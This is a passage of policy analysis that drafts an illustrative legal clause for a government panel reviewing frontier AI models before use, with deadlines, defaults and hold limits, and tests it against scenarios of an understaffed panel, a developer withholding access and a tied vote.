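The clause below combines several of these devices. Its numbers are illustrative. It assumes a six-member panel that needs four votes, a chief evaluator who runs the tests, and a schedule that lists the contents of the file and the limits on use.

1. A developer must notify the panel before using a covered model for anything except testing. The panel has 90 days from receiving the notice to decide whether the model has crossed the line.
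2. A senior executive must certify that the notice includes every item in the schedule. If the panel does not name a missing item within 10 days, the file is complete.
3. The panel may stop the clock twice, each time until the developer supplies a missing item. An independent hearing officer may stop it for as long as the developer refuses access to the model, counting from the day of the refusal.
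4. The panel may extend the period once, by up to 30 days, if it publishes its reasons. A lack of staff is not a sufficient reason.
5. During the period, the developer may run the model only to test it or make it safer. The developer may not release it, train it to do more or use it to help build another model.
6. If the panel ties, an alternate who has followed the case must vote within 7 days. The hold lasts until then.
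7. If there is still no decision, the developer may use the model for 90 days under the limits in the schedule, and afterward without them. The limits forbid publishing the weights, cap the computing power for internal research and require outside monitoring.
8. If the chief evaluator has found in writing by day 60 that the model has probably crossed the line, the hold instead continues for up to 30 days while the Secretary of Commerce decides. If the Secretary does not decide, paragraph 7 applies unless a court extends the hold at the government's request.
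9. A developer may have a hearing within 14 days of asking for one, and the government must justify the hold. Anyone the delay harms may ask a court to order a decision.
10. A default is not an approval. The panel may still decide late. A decision that a court sets aside counts as no decision, and a developer that hid a listed item cannot rely on a default.

Without stops, the longest hold is 150 days, or 157 if the panel ties. A court could extend it, but only if the government asked and proved its case.

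### The understaffed panel

On day 0 the developer sends its notice about a system that may be able to automate AI research. The chief evaluator already has four other cases. Nobody checks the file, so on day 10 it counts as complete. Day 60 passes without a preliminary finding. The panel can't extend the period because its only reason is a lack of staff.

From day 91 the developer can use the system in research, up to the computing cap and with an outside monitor. These limits end on day 180. By then the public will have had three months of full protection and three of partial protection, but the panel still won't have judged the system. If the panel is always this short of staff, every system will get the same treatment, including the dangerous ones.

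Officials might try to avoid that by signing a preliminary finding for every system on day 59. The Congressional Research Service cites a case study in which hammer clauses made an agency act quickly, but also led it to neglect other duties and leave decisions to lower-level staff. Under paragraph 9, a developer could challenge a careless finding within two weeks, but the hearings would take up more of the evaluators' time.

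No wording can make up for a regulator that is too small for its duties. According to one online commentary, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the bill's new office would have to write rules, license assessors, review incident reports, collect fees and advise on emergency orders. The case for building enough capacity is stronger than it sounds, though. Khan counts only about five frontier laboratories, and suggests that a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

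### The developer that withholds access

In the second version, the panel has enough staff. On day 8 it tells the developer that the record of internal use is missing, and the clock stops. The developer sends the record on day 20, and the clock restarts. On day 40, when 28 days of the period have run, the developer refuses to let evaluators test the model without its safeguards. The hearing officer rules on day 47 that the schedule requires this access, and stops the clock as of day 40.

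The developer now loses time by refusing. If it complies on day 100, the panel still has 62 days left, until day 162. A law that cleared the system 90 days after the notice would have rewarded the developer for refusing.

The clause works less well if the panel doesn't know what is missing. Suppose the developer leaves out an experiment in which the system improved its own training. The file looks complete, and the system may come into limited use on day 91. Paragraph 10 cancels the default if the experiment is discovered, and the executive who certified the file has some reason to be careful. Neither helps if nobody finds out, so the law would also need to protect employees who report the omission.

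A developer that shares its evidence but forbids publication, as Anthropic did with METR, isn't withholding anything from the panel. The panel can rely on that evidence in its decision, and a judge can read it in private.

### The tied panel

In the third version, the file is complete and the evaluators have finished, but the panel splits 3–3 on day 88. The alternate has until day 95 to break the tie, and the hold continues in the meantime. Everyone with an interest in the case will have known for months that the alternate might cast the deciding vote, so the rules on lobbying and conflicts of interest must cover the alternate too.

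Suppose the alternate withdraws on day 94 because of a conflict of interest. If the chief evaluator made no preliminary finding, limited use begins after day 95. The three members who wanted a restriction lose, but they keep the weights from being published for another 90 days. All six members should have to publish their reasons, as at FERC.

If the chief evaluator finds by day 60 that the system has probably crossed the line, the case goes to the Secretary, who has until day 125 to decide. A Secretary who wants the system released can let that date pass. Paragraph 8 then allows a court to extend the hold, but only at the government's request, which this Secretary is unlikely to make. A legislature could address this by letting the chief evaluator go to court without the Secretary's permission, though the president might still be able to dismiss the chief evaluator for doing so.
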